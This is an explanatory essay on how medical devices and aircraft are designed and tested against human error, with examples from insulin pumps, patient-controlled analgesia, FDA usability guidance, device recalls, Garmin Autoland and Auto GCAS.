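Some glucose sensors need the wearer to calibrate them. The wearer pricks a finger, measures the glucose in a drop of blood and enters the result, which the system uses to interpret the sensor's signal. A wrong entry can distort every reading until the next calibration, and the pump uses those readings to dose insulin.

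Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, recommend that the system accept a calibration only when glucose is normal and steady, or at least warn the wearer of the risk. They add that if the finger test roughly agrees with the sensor, the system should not recalibrate the sensor, since the test also has errors. If they disagree, the wearer should repeat the test once or twice, and the software should discard any result that does not fit the others.

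Suppose a glucose sensor reads 110 mg/dL and the wearer enters 210 as the fingerstick result. A second test gives 112 and a third 115, so the software discards the 210. Repeating the test works for a typing slip or a single bad test strip. But if the wearer has sugar on the finger, all three tests may be wrong in the same way, and the software could discard the sensor's correct value. Some newer sensors, such as Medtronic's Guardian 4, need no calibration, according to Royston and colleagues. These sensors avoid the problem by removing the step in which the wearer can make the mistake.

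Plausibility checks are less useful for meals. A pump can easily flag an entry of 610 grams of carbohydrate. But someone who misjudges a 60-gram lunch by 60% enters either 24 or 96 grams, and both are ordinary amounts for a meal. A check strict enough to flag these entries would also flag many correct ones.

### Limiting the harm

Many patients control their own pain relief after surgery by pressing a button on a pump, which delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine. Too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing, but it usually makes them drowsy first. A sedated patient does not press the button, so the pump gives no more. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *PCA by Proxy* (2005) describes this as a built-in safety feature that people often overlook.

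The pain-relief pump can tolerate an unconscious operator because doing nothing is the safe response to an opioid overdose, and a patient disabled by the overdose can't make it worse by requesting another dose. Low glucose, by contrast, disables the person who needs to act.

The protection disappears when somebody else presses the button. In one case from Pennsylvania, a doctor found a patient's boyfriend pressing it for her. Her blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 40% but recovered after staff stopped the pump and gave her oxygen. In another, nurses kept pressing the button for a 72-year-old woman who was barely responsive after cancer surgery. She had a cardiac arrest after two days and died months later without regaining consciousness. Of 15 reported cases in a national error database, 12 involved family members, two a nurse and one a pharmacist.

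The pumps have a second defence, a *lockout* during which pressing the button has no effect. *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) reports that it usually lasts 6 to 15 minutes. The pump may also limit the total dose per hour or other period. The 72-year-old's pump allowed 1 mg of morphine every 10 minutes, up to 6 mg an hour, or 288 mg over 48 hours. These limits could slow an overdose but did not respond to her condition, whereas a patient's own drowsiness stops the doses when they start to become dangerous. The Pennsylvania advisory suggests that staff calculate how much a patient would receive by taking every permitted dose, which is a good way to check any limit of this kind.

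Even without a proxy, a patient who stops requesting doses is not always safe. Fazio and Firestone describe a 69-year-old man whose pump delivered opioid only on demand. He was awake at 02:45, and staff found him unresponsive at 04:05. He later died. He had kidney disease, was taking another drug linked to breathing problems after surgery, and had needed extra oxygen that evening. A patient who falls asleep stops requesting opioid, but the amount already in the body can still cause harm. If the pump also delivers a constant background dose, the protection is weaker still, because that dose continues during sleep.

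*JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005) reports that one hospital system planned to put signs on its pumps saying that only patients should press the button. A sign helps only if people read and obey it. Banning everyone else from pressing the button would also exclude young children and others who cannot press it. Some hospitals let trained nurses or parents press it for them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites a review of 10,079 such children, in which 39 had serious events requiring resuscitation and none of the children died. A third of the 39 were less than three months old. So a proxy can be reasonably safe with training and close observation, which replace the protection that the patient's drowsiness would have given.

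Automated insulin systems use a similar limit. Insulin starts to act 10 to 15 minutes after an injection and peaks after one to two hours, so a person or an algorithm may respond to glucose that is still high by giving another dose too soon. Beneyto and colleagues used a control system that limits *insulin on board*, the insulin that the body has received but not yet used. Suppose the cap is 4 units and 3 are still active. The controller can add only 1, even if it calculates that 3 more would be right. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the cap limits the extra drop to 50 mg/dL instead of 150.

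The same cap is a problem when the wearer does need 3 more units, for instance after a large meal they forgot to announce. Beneyto and colleagues use a cap that adapts over time to improve control after meals.

### Detecting a mistake afterwards

Beneyto and colleagues designed a monitor to detect patients' mistakes. It runs four models of the body in parallel. One assumes that the patient has eaten the announced meal, another that the patient is resting or fasting, a third that exercise has made the body more sensitive to insulin, and a fourth that the patient has eaten a recommended snack. Each model predicts a range for the next glucose reading, and a reading outside that range is evidence against that model.

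The monitor combines these results with the patient's reports. After a meal announcement, it switches to the meal model. If that model still does not fit the readings after 15 minutes, the monitor classifies the error as a misjudged meal. It detects an unannounced meal when the patient has announced nothing, the resting model no longer fits, and glucose is above 160 mg/dL and has risen for half an hour. It detects a missed snack when glucose does not respond as the snack model predicts.

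The researchers tested the monitor on ten simulated adults in four scenarios of four days each. They overstated or understated a third of the meal announcements by 60% and had the patients skip ten recommended snacks.

| Event | Recognised | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 461 of 480 (96.0%) | 1 | 13 minutes |
| Exercise | 20 of 20 | 0 | 55 minutes |
| Missed snack | 8 of 10 | 0 | 17 minutes |
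| Misjudged meal | 73 of 160 (45.6%) | 20 | 28 minutes |

In the first row, the patients' own announcements triggered the switch to the meal model and the readings only confirmed it, so the 96% rate may not hold for meals that nobody announced. The result for missed snacks is based on ten events, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The monitor missed more than half of the badly misjudged meals, partly because the controller compensated for the errors. If a patient announces too little carbohydrate, glucose starts to rise and the controller adds insulin. If the patient announces too much, the controller reduces insulin. Glucose may therefore stay close to what the meal model predicts, which makes the error hard to detect. Beneyto and colleagues expect such errors to be easier to detect in people whose insulin is not adjusted by an algorithm.

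The errors that the monitor misses may therefore be the less harmful ones, so its detection rate of 45.6% may understate its value. But hidden errors can still cause trouble, because a patient who never sees the effect of a bad estimate has no reason to improve and will be badly prepared if the automation stops. This is a version of Bainbridge's warning that automation can conceal a failure by compensating for it. A pump could reduce the problem by showing the patient how much insulin it had added or withheld to correct each meal estimate.

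False alarms limit how the pump can respond to a detection. Over 160 simulated patient-days, the monitor falsely reported a misjudged meal 20 times, or once every eight days. About one alarm in five was false, but a third of the meals in these simulations were badly misjudged. For a careful patient who misjudges one meal in ten, the same monitor would catch about 22 errors in 480 meals and still raise about 20 false alarms. If the pump changed the dose after every alarm, nearly half of the changes would be for mistakes the patient had not made.

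### Reversing the mistake

A mistake is easiest to reverse when the device can do so without the user's help. If a patient announces exercise, the system that Beneyto and colleagues used recommends a snack, cuts the insulin, reduces the next mealtime dose and responds more cautiously for six hours after the session. These are sensible precautions against low glucose during exercise, but they all raise glucose if the patient then doesn't exercise.

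The researchers simulated this false announcement with and without the monitor. The monitor let the system cancel the precautions 20 minutes after the announced start if the readings showed no sign of exercise. Over the next 11 hours, the median time in range was 62.0% with the monitor, compared with 38.3% without it. Average glucose was 155 mg/dL instead of 212, and neither group had any low glucose.

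This is a large gain, but the test did not include cases where the patient really exercises and the monitor does not detect it. In the other simulations, the monitor took an average of 55 minutes to detect exercise. The system can cancel the precautions just 40 minutes after the announcement, so it might sometimes restore the insulin during a real workout. It reduces this risk by requiring glucose to be above 150 mg/dL first.

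An overdose of insulin is harder to reverse, because a pump that holds only insulin cannot undo a dose. *Design of a Modular Safety System for the Artificial Pancreas* (2012) describes a separate safety monitor that predicts low glucose, sounds an alarm and texts a doctor. Before one session of its first clinical trial, a participant took about 3 units of insulin too many. The controller cut her insulin, and after the monitor's alerts she ate extra carbohydrate four times. She still had low glucose, but it was manageable.

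The monitor runs separately from the controller, so a fault in the controller need not disable it. The two still share a glucose sensor because space on the body is limited, and a bad reading can cause errors in both. Blauw and colleagues recommend that the pump return to the wearer's preset insulin rates if sensor readings have been missing for more than 10 to 20 minutes. These rates cannot adjust to a missed meal, but they do not require anyone to wake up and choose a dose.

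### Asking less of the user

A pump can also avoid mistakes by requiring simpler information. Wearers of the iLet, a system available in the US, announce a meal by choosing one of three sizes instead of counting carbohydrates.

Suppose a pump has three buttons, with hypothetical values of 30, 60 and 90 grams. Nobody can enter 610 grams by mistake, and the largest possible slip is 60 grams. But a person who correctly judges a meal at 75 grams has to choose 60 or 90, an error of 15. That is less than the 20-gram errors known to worsen control, so someone who counts well probably loses little. In a feasibility study that Royston and colleagues describe, adolescents who used three preset meal announcements with another pump, the MiniMed 780G, still met international glucose targets.

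Other systems do not require the user to announce meals at all. The table compares some of their results with those of CamAPS FX, which relies on the user to enter meals.

| System | Mealtime input | Users | Average time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | Carbohydrate entry | All ages, everyday use | 73% |
| CamAPS HX | None | Adults with poor control beforehand | 50% |
| Open-source system | None | 16 adolescents | 81% |
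| Insulin and glucagon system | None | Adults, for 12 months | 80% |

The groups started from very different levels, so the difference of 23 percentage points between the first two rows does not measure the benefit of announcing meals. The adults who used CamAPS HX had spent only about 37% of the time in range before, so they gained 13 points. The 16 adolescents did remarkably well, but a group that small may not be typical. The study of insulin and glucagon had no comparison group.

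Other evidence suggests that glucose control does worsen without meal announcements. High glucose after meals is relatively common in trials without them. One trial tested whether empagliflozin, a drug that lowers glucose, could make up for the missing announcements, but patients' control was still worse than with a system that received them. Among adult and child users of the Omnipod 5, those who gave themselves at least four mealtime or correction doses a day had a median time in range of 72.4%, compared with 59.9% for those who gave fewer. People who dose more often may also take better care of themselves in other ways, so the announcements probably account for only part of this difference.

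Adding a second hormone, glucagon, can help because it raises glucose. This lets the algorithm give insulin more aggressively and gives the pump a way to correct an insulin overdose. But the patient has to wear two pumps and two infusion sets, each of which can fail, and some people had nausea or skin reactions.

The best choice therefore depends on the patient. Someone who announces nearly every meal accurately would probably lose some glucose control by no longer doing so, but for someone who forgets most announcements, an average of 50% of time in range may be a big improvement. A maker that tests only with reliable users will measure the loss of control but not the benefit to forgetful users.

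### What protection costs

Protections can prevent correct actions as well as mistakes. Pain-relief pumps may have *hard* limits, which staff cannot override, and *soft* limits, which they can override after a warning. A hard limit stops a tenfold programming error, but it may also block the right dose for a patient used to opioids. A soft limit allows that dose, but a nurse who mistakes a tenfold overdose for the right dose can also confirm it. Hard limits make most sense for doses that would be dangerous for almost anyone.

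Frequent alarms can also be a problem. The separate safety monitor for insulin delivery sounded 46 alarms in 12 sessions of about a day each. Its designers suggest that the alarms were highly specific because glucose was at a similar level each time, 82 mg/dL on average. But a monitor designed to sound as glucose approaches a threshold will tend to sound at similar levels anyway. The participants ate carbohydrate after the alarms, so nobody can tell how many would otherwise have had low glucose. About four alarms a day may be acceptable in a clinic, but people at home may start to ignore them, as Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn can happen when robots give too many reports or false alarms.

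Expert users may work around a protection that gets in their way. People who build their own insulin systems can choose an algorithm, set their own insulin sensitivity and decide whether to announce meals. Royston and colleagues note that several older Medtronic pumps work with these systems only if they run early versions of their software, so a person who wants this freedom may keep an old pump and go without later updates. The do-it-yourself systems have done well in trials, so their users are not simply being reckless. But a restriction that leads skilled users to use unapproved equipment protects them less than its designers intended.

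A maker can instead let users adjust the device within a safe range. CamAPS FX has a default glucose target of 104 mg/dL, but the user can choose any target from 80 to 200. The Omnipod 5 also offers a choice of targets. In data from everyday use, people who chose its lowest target, 110 mg/dL, spent the most time with low glucose, but the average stayed under 2% of the time at every target, less than half the recommended maximum of 4%. These users chose their own targets, so the result does not show that the lowest one would be equally safe for everyone.

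## How are devices tested for the mistakes of inexperienced users?

A pump that offers three meal sizes relies on users to judge the size of the meal they are about to eat and press the right button. Its maker has to check assumptions like these before selling the device. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked usability problems with medical devices in the home as the top health-technology hazard for 2024, according to *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems*.

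Three documents guide how devices are checked. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing medical device risks. As Blauw and colleagues summarise it, the maker identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, which deals with the risks that arise from how people use the device. The third is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US device regulator, revised in August 2026 for the first time in ten years. The consultancies Research Collective and Emergo by UL report in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the revision updates the definitions and leaves the process essentially unchanged.

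### From a list of tasks to a list of dangers

The maker first breaks the use of the device into tasks. The FDA's 2016 edition lists seven for a fingerstick glucose meter, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. For each task, the maker works out what a user might do wrong and what harm could follow. The FDA calls such a mistake a *use error*, which is an action or failure to act that the maker did not expect and that led to a result the user did not expect. The result must be one that did or could cause harm, and device failure must not be its only cause. The definition does not specify whether the user or the design is to blame.

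A task is *critical* if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The invented entries below show part of such an analysis for an insulin pump.

| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Severity | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a meal | Types 61 grams for 16 | Severe low glucose | Serious | Yes |
| Respond to a low-glucose alarm | Sleeps through it | Severe low glucose | Serious | Yes |
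| Change the infusion set | Leaves the tube disconnected | Dangerously high glucose | Serious | Yes |
| Download last month's readings | Picks the wrong month | Longer clinic visit | Minor | No |

Analysts will not think of every error, so the FDA also recommends searching complaint and recall records for similar devices, watching people use those devices, and testing early mock-ups with users.

### Why severity counts for more than probability

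The table has no column for probability, and neither does the format that two FDA human-factors specialists presented in July 2026 (Fiala and Maiorana, in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*). ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but the FDA explained in 2016 that "probability is very difficult to determine for use errors" and that many cannot be anticipated until people try the device. It therefore considers severity more meaningful when a maker decides whether an error needs attention.

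Nuclear analysts estimate error probabilities for trained crews doing defined jobs. A pump maker would need estimates for users such as the parents of a one-year-old and a 75-year-old with failing eyesight. Guessing these probabilities would also make it easy for the maker to dismiss a fatal error as too rare to matter.

Severity does not help much in choosing between critical tasks. Most tasks that affect an insulin dose are critical, so a maker that can afford only one redesign would like to know which error is most common. Makers do consider probability later in the process, since one way to control a hazard is to make the error less likely.

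### Design first, warnings last

ISO 14971 ranks inherently safe design as the best way to control a hazard, followed by protective measures such as interlocks and alerts, and then information such as warnings and training. According to the FDA, information comes last because a label may not be at hand when the user needs it and people forget their training.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the user of a dialysis machine swaps the connections for fresh and used fluid. Giving the two ports different connectors makes the mistake impossible, and the FDA's table lists no further test for that fix. More distinctive labels on the fluid containers might also work, but the maker would have to test them with users. Similarly, a maker that finds serious errors in its final test and proposes more training has to provide data showing that the training reduces the risk enough.

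### Testing with representative users

In the final test, called human factors validation, people who represent the intended users perform every critical task with the finished design. Most tests simulate use, for example on a manikin. Participants may consult the manual if real users would have it, but nobody tells them to. They get the same training as real users, which may be none. The maker waits an hour, or sometimes days, between any training and the test, so that participants have time to forget some of it, as real users would. For a public defibrillator, each participant should get only one attempt, because the practice would make a second attempt unrealistic.

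Test conditions should include dim light, distractions or several alarms at once if these could affect how people use the device. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS would not have met this standard because it left out the alarms that accompanied a false sensor reading.

Observers record errors and *close calls*, in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers in time. They then interview the participants. In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, three people start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two people who made no error say the same. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again. The FDA regards such a test as mainly qualitative. It is meant to find the cause of an error, and there is no acceptable error rate for the device to meet.

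Redesigning a device cannot eliminate every error. The FDA describes participants testing a meter who skipped a disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, although they had read the warning and knew the risk. They said they just didn't do it that way. A clearer screen would not have prevented this violation. The FDA would accept the remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it.

### What 15 users can reveal

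The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a proportion p of users makes a certain error during the test, the chance that it appears at least once among 15 people is

1 − (1 − p)^15

| Share of users who make the error | Chance that it appears among 15 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
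| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

If none of the 15 participants makes the error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. A test in which nobody makes the error is therefore good evidence against very common errors but almost no evidence against rare ones.

Rare errors matter because people use these devices so often. Suppose wearers make a dangerous typing error at one meal in 1,000. A test in which 15 people each enter one meal would almost certainly miss the error, but 100,000 wearers eating three meals a day would make it 300 times daily.

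The FDA supports the figure of 15 participants with a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Samples of 15 of them encountered 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were presumably those that the 60 participants encountered. An error made by 1% of users has a 55% chance of not occurring among 60 people, in which case it would be missing from the known problems. The FDA acknowledges that a formula for the correct sample size would be extremely difficult to develop, and calls 15 a practical minimum.

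The way a maker groups users for testing can matter more than the number of participants. Suppose one user in ten has poor eyesight and half of them misread the dose. That is 5% of all users, so a mixed group of 15 has a 54% chance of revealing the problem. A group of 15 people with poor eyesight would reveal it almost every time. The FDA mentions that users of diabetes devices may have eye or nerve damage from the disease. It also separates children from adults and professionals from lay people.

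Even well-chosen test participants are normally awake, reasonably healthy and aware that somebody is watching. The test can show whether a new user understands a low-glucose alarm, but not whether the alarm would wake them at night or whether they could still think clearly enough to respond.

### Which results the regulator sees

Since 1 August 2026, the FDA has sorted applications into three categories, and it expects validation results only in the third. Fiala and Maiorana stress that makers should consider human factors during development in every case. A new blood lancet has critical tasks but may not need test results, because it is simple and resembles devices on the market for years. An insulin pump would probably need them. According to humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, the FDA names infusion pumps as devices with known use errors, which weighs in favour of testing.

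One of the FDA's examples is harder to defend. In it, a maker changes how well its software detects growths in the gut but leaves the screen, users and instructions the same. The FDA puts this in the lowest category, which requires only a short statement that the change does not affect human factors. But the breast-screening studies found that a tool's pattern of misses and false marks can change how carefully people look. Other parts of the application may test how well doctors perform with the new version, but a reviewer should not assume that doctors will behave the same way just because the screen is the same.

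### Using a computer to search for errors

*Model checking* can find dangerous errors no matter how rarely people make them. An analyst describes the device as a set of states, such as "waiting for a meal entry" or "delivering insulin", and the button presses that move it between them. The analyst also describes the correct way to do the task and the hazard to avoid. Software then adds mistakes to the task, such as skipping or repeating a step, and checks every resulting sequence of actions. It either shows that no sequence leads to the hazard or produces one that does.

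On a simplified insulin pump, the wearer enters the grams of carbohydrate in a meal and presses "confirm". The hazard is two doses for one meal. Correct use never causes this, but if the pump keeps the entry on the screen after delivering the dose, the wearer can cause it with one mistake, by pressing "confirm" again. If the designer makes the pump clear the entry after each dose, the analysis software will find no single mistake that causes a double dose. If the analyst allows two mistakes, the software will find that the wearer can still forget the first dose and repeat both steps. Clearing the screen does not prevent this, but reducing the second dose to account for insulin still active from the first might.

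Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass, two human-factors engineers, applied this approach in 2013 to the programming of a patient-controlled pain-relief pump. Their software started from the correct procedure and generated errors in which a person misjudges when to begin, repeat or finish an activity. With it, they found a sequence that caused a problem, then used the same method to compare possible solutions.

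Ten actions at each of eight steps give 100 million sequences, so analysts usually have to simplify the device and limit the number of errors they consider. A proof applies only to the model, which may differ from the pump the factory ships. The method also doesn't show how likely anyone is to press "confirm" twice. It works well alongside a test with users, who may reveal mistakes the analyst left out of the model.

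### Simulated patients

Simulated patients can show what a wrong dose does to the body, which a model of the buttons does not. They also let researchers test thousands of mistakes without harming anyone. Blauw and colleagues suggest that simulating an entire automated insulin system may uncover safety problems and speed up approval. Beneyto and colleagues used simulated patients to test their monitor for patients' mistakes.

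But simulated patients make only the mistakes their programmers give them. In the monitor's tests, every misjudged meal was wrong by 60%, whereas real people's errors vary widely. A simulated patient also never ignores an alarm unless programmed to.

Programmers may also treat mistakes as independent when they are not. A wearer who forgets to announce a meal on a bad day may be more likely to ignore an alarm. Records from pumps in everyday use could help programmers model these patterns more realistically.

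### An expert review of the MiniMed 770G

Experts can also inspect a device without testing any users. For *A heuristics matrix* (2025), two researchers assessed how easy the MiniMed 770G insulin pump is to learn. They used a digital prototype and the manuals to check three tasks against 14 general rules of good design, such as giving clear feedback and using the user's language.

An insulin pump can have five kinds of user: the wearer, a regular carer, a wearer who depends on someone else to run the pump, an occasional carer, and a stranger who has to help in an emergency. The distinction is useful because a wearer who normally runs the pump can come to depend on someone else during severe low blood sugar, and that person may never have seen an insulin pump.

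| Task | Rule violations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop insulin delivery | 9 | The option is near the bottom of the main menu |
| Restart delivery | 6 | The screen mentions only background insulin, so a stranger may wonder about the mealtime dose |
| Change the background insulin pattern | 12 | "A" and "P" stand for a.m. and p.m. |

The researchers judged that training would enable the wearer and regular carer to overcome most of these problems, but that occasional carers and strangers might struggle. They recommended moving the option to stop insulin to the top of the menu, which would help a stranger without hindering an experienced wearer.

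These counts are not error rates, and more violations do not necessarily mean more danger. For example, the background pattern setting is more than seven menus deep, so a stranger would have trouble finding it, but would have no reason to change it in an emergency. The researchers assume their review caught about 75% of the problems, a figure that comes from reviews by three to five experts. The researchers also acknowledge that their method needs validation.

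They also argue that testing emergencies on real users would be unethical, even in a mock-up, because of the stress. This seems too strict. Volunteers regularly use defibrillators on manikins, and a maker could ask 15 people who have never seen an insulin pump to stop the insulin from one attached to a manikin. The FDA already advises makers to evaluate use by "unintended but foreseeable users" as far as possible.

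### A recall that no usability test would have prevented

In February 2026, Medtronic began warning owners of the same pump about a problem the review had not covered. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026), the pump can deliver too much insulin when it is higher than the infusion site and too little when it is lower, because gravity changes the fluid pressure. An overdose could cause a coma or death. The record covers 95,704 units of the 770G, and several other series of MiniMed pumps have the same problem. The FDA attributes the problem to the device's design.

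The notice mentions parents who lift the pump while operating it for a child. A parent could press every button correctly and still cause an overdose. An observer in a usability test would record a success because the parent made no use error, and an engineer measuring the pump's output on a level bench could also miss the problem. To find it, testers would have to measure how much insulin the pump delivers in the positions in which people hold and wear it.

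Medtronic's remedy is a warning in the user guide not to place the pump more than 14 inches (35.5 cm) above the infusion site. This is the weakest of the three kinds of control, although redesigning pumps that people already own may be impractical. A wearer who leaves the pump on a shelf above the bed will now be going against the instructions, so an investigator could attribute a resulting overdose to use error even though the pump has the same fault as before.

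Faults in other devices have also misled users or left them to detect the problem themselves. Some FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low, which could lead people to eat unnecessarily or skip insulin. The FDA says that by 7 January 2026 the maker had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. The wearers may have responded sensibly to the wrong readings. In *Insulin Pump Recall*, the FDA warns that Omnipod pumps with torn tubing may leak insulin without triggering any alert. Wearers might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, or nothing at all. The maker had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May 2026, and told customers to stop using the affected pumps.

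Recalls are a poor guide to how often each kind of problem occurs. A torn tube leaves physical evidence, and a manufacturer can trace it to a production lot, but someone who types 61 instead of 16, feels ill and drinks some juice may never report the mistake.

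## What can a system do when nobody can take over?

An operator may be unconscious or far away, and some systems have no operator on board. When nobody can take over, a system's options after a failure depend on whether it has a *safe state*, a condition it can reach and hold without causing harm, and on how long it can stay there.

| System | What it can do alone | How long that is safe |
|---|---|---|
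| Car | Stop | Hours in a car park, perhaps seconds in a motorway lane |
| Insulin pump | Return to the wearer's preset rate | Often some hours, but not if glucose is already low |
| Reactor with passive cooling | Shut down and cool itself | About three days in one design |
| Aircraft | Keep flying | Until the fuel runs out |

A system can also be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *constraint set*, the states in which no limit has been broken, from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can stay within its limits. In the paper's example, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

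At that speed, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 125 metres. An automatic brake could therefore wait until the wall is about 125 metres away. If the car first gives the driver three seconds to respond, it has to sound the warning at about 260 metres, which makes the safe set smaller.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by going to its safe state. A system with no safe state within reach has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. This takes more redundancy. If two sensors disagree, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it can only switch the function off. With three sensors, it can follow the two that agree.

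Software that compared the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors could have switched MCAS off when their readings differed. That would have been a reasonable safe state because the pilots could fly without MCAS. If the aircraft had needed MCAS to stay in the air, two sensors would not have been enough.

Suppose each channel (a sensor and its computer) fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others:

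| Channels | Rule | Flights on which the function is lost or wrong, per million |
|---|---|---|
| One | Trust it | 1,000 |
| Two | Switch off if they disagree | About 2,000 |
| Three | Follow the majority | About 3 |

The second channel doubles the number of failures, but nearly all of them are safe shutdowns instead of wrong outputs. The third lets the function continue instead of shutting down. These figures depend heavily on the channels failing independently. If one failure in a hundred disables all three channels at once, the last figure rises from 3 to about 13 per million, and most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

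### A landing that a passenger can start

Airliners that land themselves in fog need double or triple redundancy in their autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, according to The Air Current. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, thought this would cost too much for small aircraft. Its Emergency Autoland system lands an aircraft when the pilot cannot fly it.

The inspiration was a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure. The crew did not answer air traffic controllers for nearly four hours, and the aircraft then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Air Force pilots who intercepted it saw what looked like frost on the windshields but had no way to take control of it.

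The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways the system can start. It can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds. It can make the same check after an automatic emergency descent. Or somebody can press a button, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority says is within passengers' reach. The system then chooses an airport based on weather, wind and runway length, broadcasts a Mayday call and flies there. It lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

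The passenger's task is even simpler than that of someone using a public defibrillator, who has to place two pads correctly. Garmin worried that frantic passengers might do things they shouldn't, so it gave them a touchscreen to talk to air traffic control and keep their hands away from the flight controls.

According to the FAA, the system cannot detect other aircraft, closed runways, or vehicles on a runway. It also cannot break off a landing and try again. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns, which is safe only while it has fuel and the air ahead is clear.

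Garmin and the FAA accepted lower reliability for Autoland than for an airliner because they compared it with an aircraft that nobody is flying. If Autoland failed on one landing in 100, it would reduce an almost certain crash to a 1% risk when the pilot is unconscious. But using it in place of a healthy pilot who would crash once in 10,000 landings would make landing a hundred times as dangerous.

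The first real emergency, on 20 December 2025, did not fit either case neatly. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft safely near Denver, although the pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were conscious throughout.

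The pilots chose to leave the system on. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator's reasons, which included cloud, ice, mountains and not knowing why the pressure had failed. The operator says the pilots were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned, so they were the backup for a system whose designers had assumed there would be none. With Autoland on, they could apparently talk only on the emergency frequency, and the flight manual supplement omitted the fact that Autoland cannot abort a landing.

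Leaving it on may still have been the right decision. Two pilots in masks, descending through icy cloud over mountains, are more likely to make a serious mistake than the healthy pilot in the example above. But an incapacitated crew could not have cancelled the system if it had gone wrong, so the flight did not fully test the case Garmin designed for.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). At the usual confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Nearly all the evidence for the system's reliability comes from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis.

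Cirrus, which makes light aircraft, has a simpler device, a parachute for the whole aircraft, that comes closer to giving an aircraft a safe state in the air. Cirrus credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since 2002. It doesn't need a runway, but somebody normally has to decide to use it. New Cirrus SR-series aircraft carry both systems.

### Overriding a trained pilot

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered US Air Force service in late 2014, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, unless the pilot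 overrides it.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student to recover three times, and a recorded voice in the cockpit gave warnings. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the instructor's third order and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

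An alarm would have been of little use even if it had woken the student, because the aircraft was losing at least 900 feet a second on average. Even the three-second delay that the FAA allows airline pilots in cruise would have used up another 2,700 feet.

One might expect such a system to put avoiding the ground first. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, ranks that third:

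1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its sensor readings, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid the ground.

The reason for this order is that pilots can disable a system that annoys them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier ground-collision warnings, or turned them off, because so many were false. Suppose a design prevents 99% of these crashes when it is on, but half of the pilots switch it off. It would prevent about 50% of crashes across the fleet, fewer than a design that prevents 90% and that every pilot leaves on.

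*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that the interventions pilots accept are "timely and aggressive". A gentle manoeuvre would have to begin earlier, when a pilot flying low on purpose might still be about to pull up. The system avoids most of these conflicts with the pilot by waiting until the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe set and then pulling up hard. Where that edge lies depends on the aircraft. Slower, less powerful aircraft cannot climb as well as a fighter, so the FAA project's version also has to consider climbing turns to the left and right.

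Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles by making the machine the backstop for the person. The backstop inequality still applies, so the system has to rescue more aircraft than it endangers by interfering.

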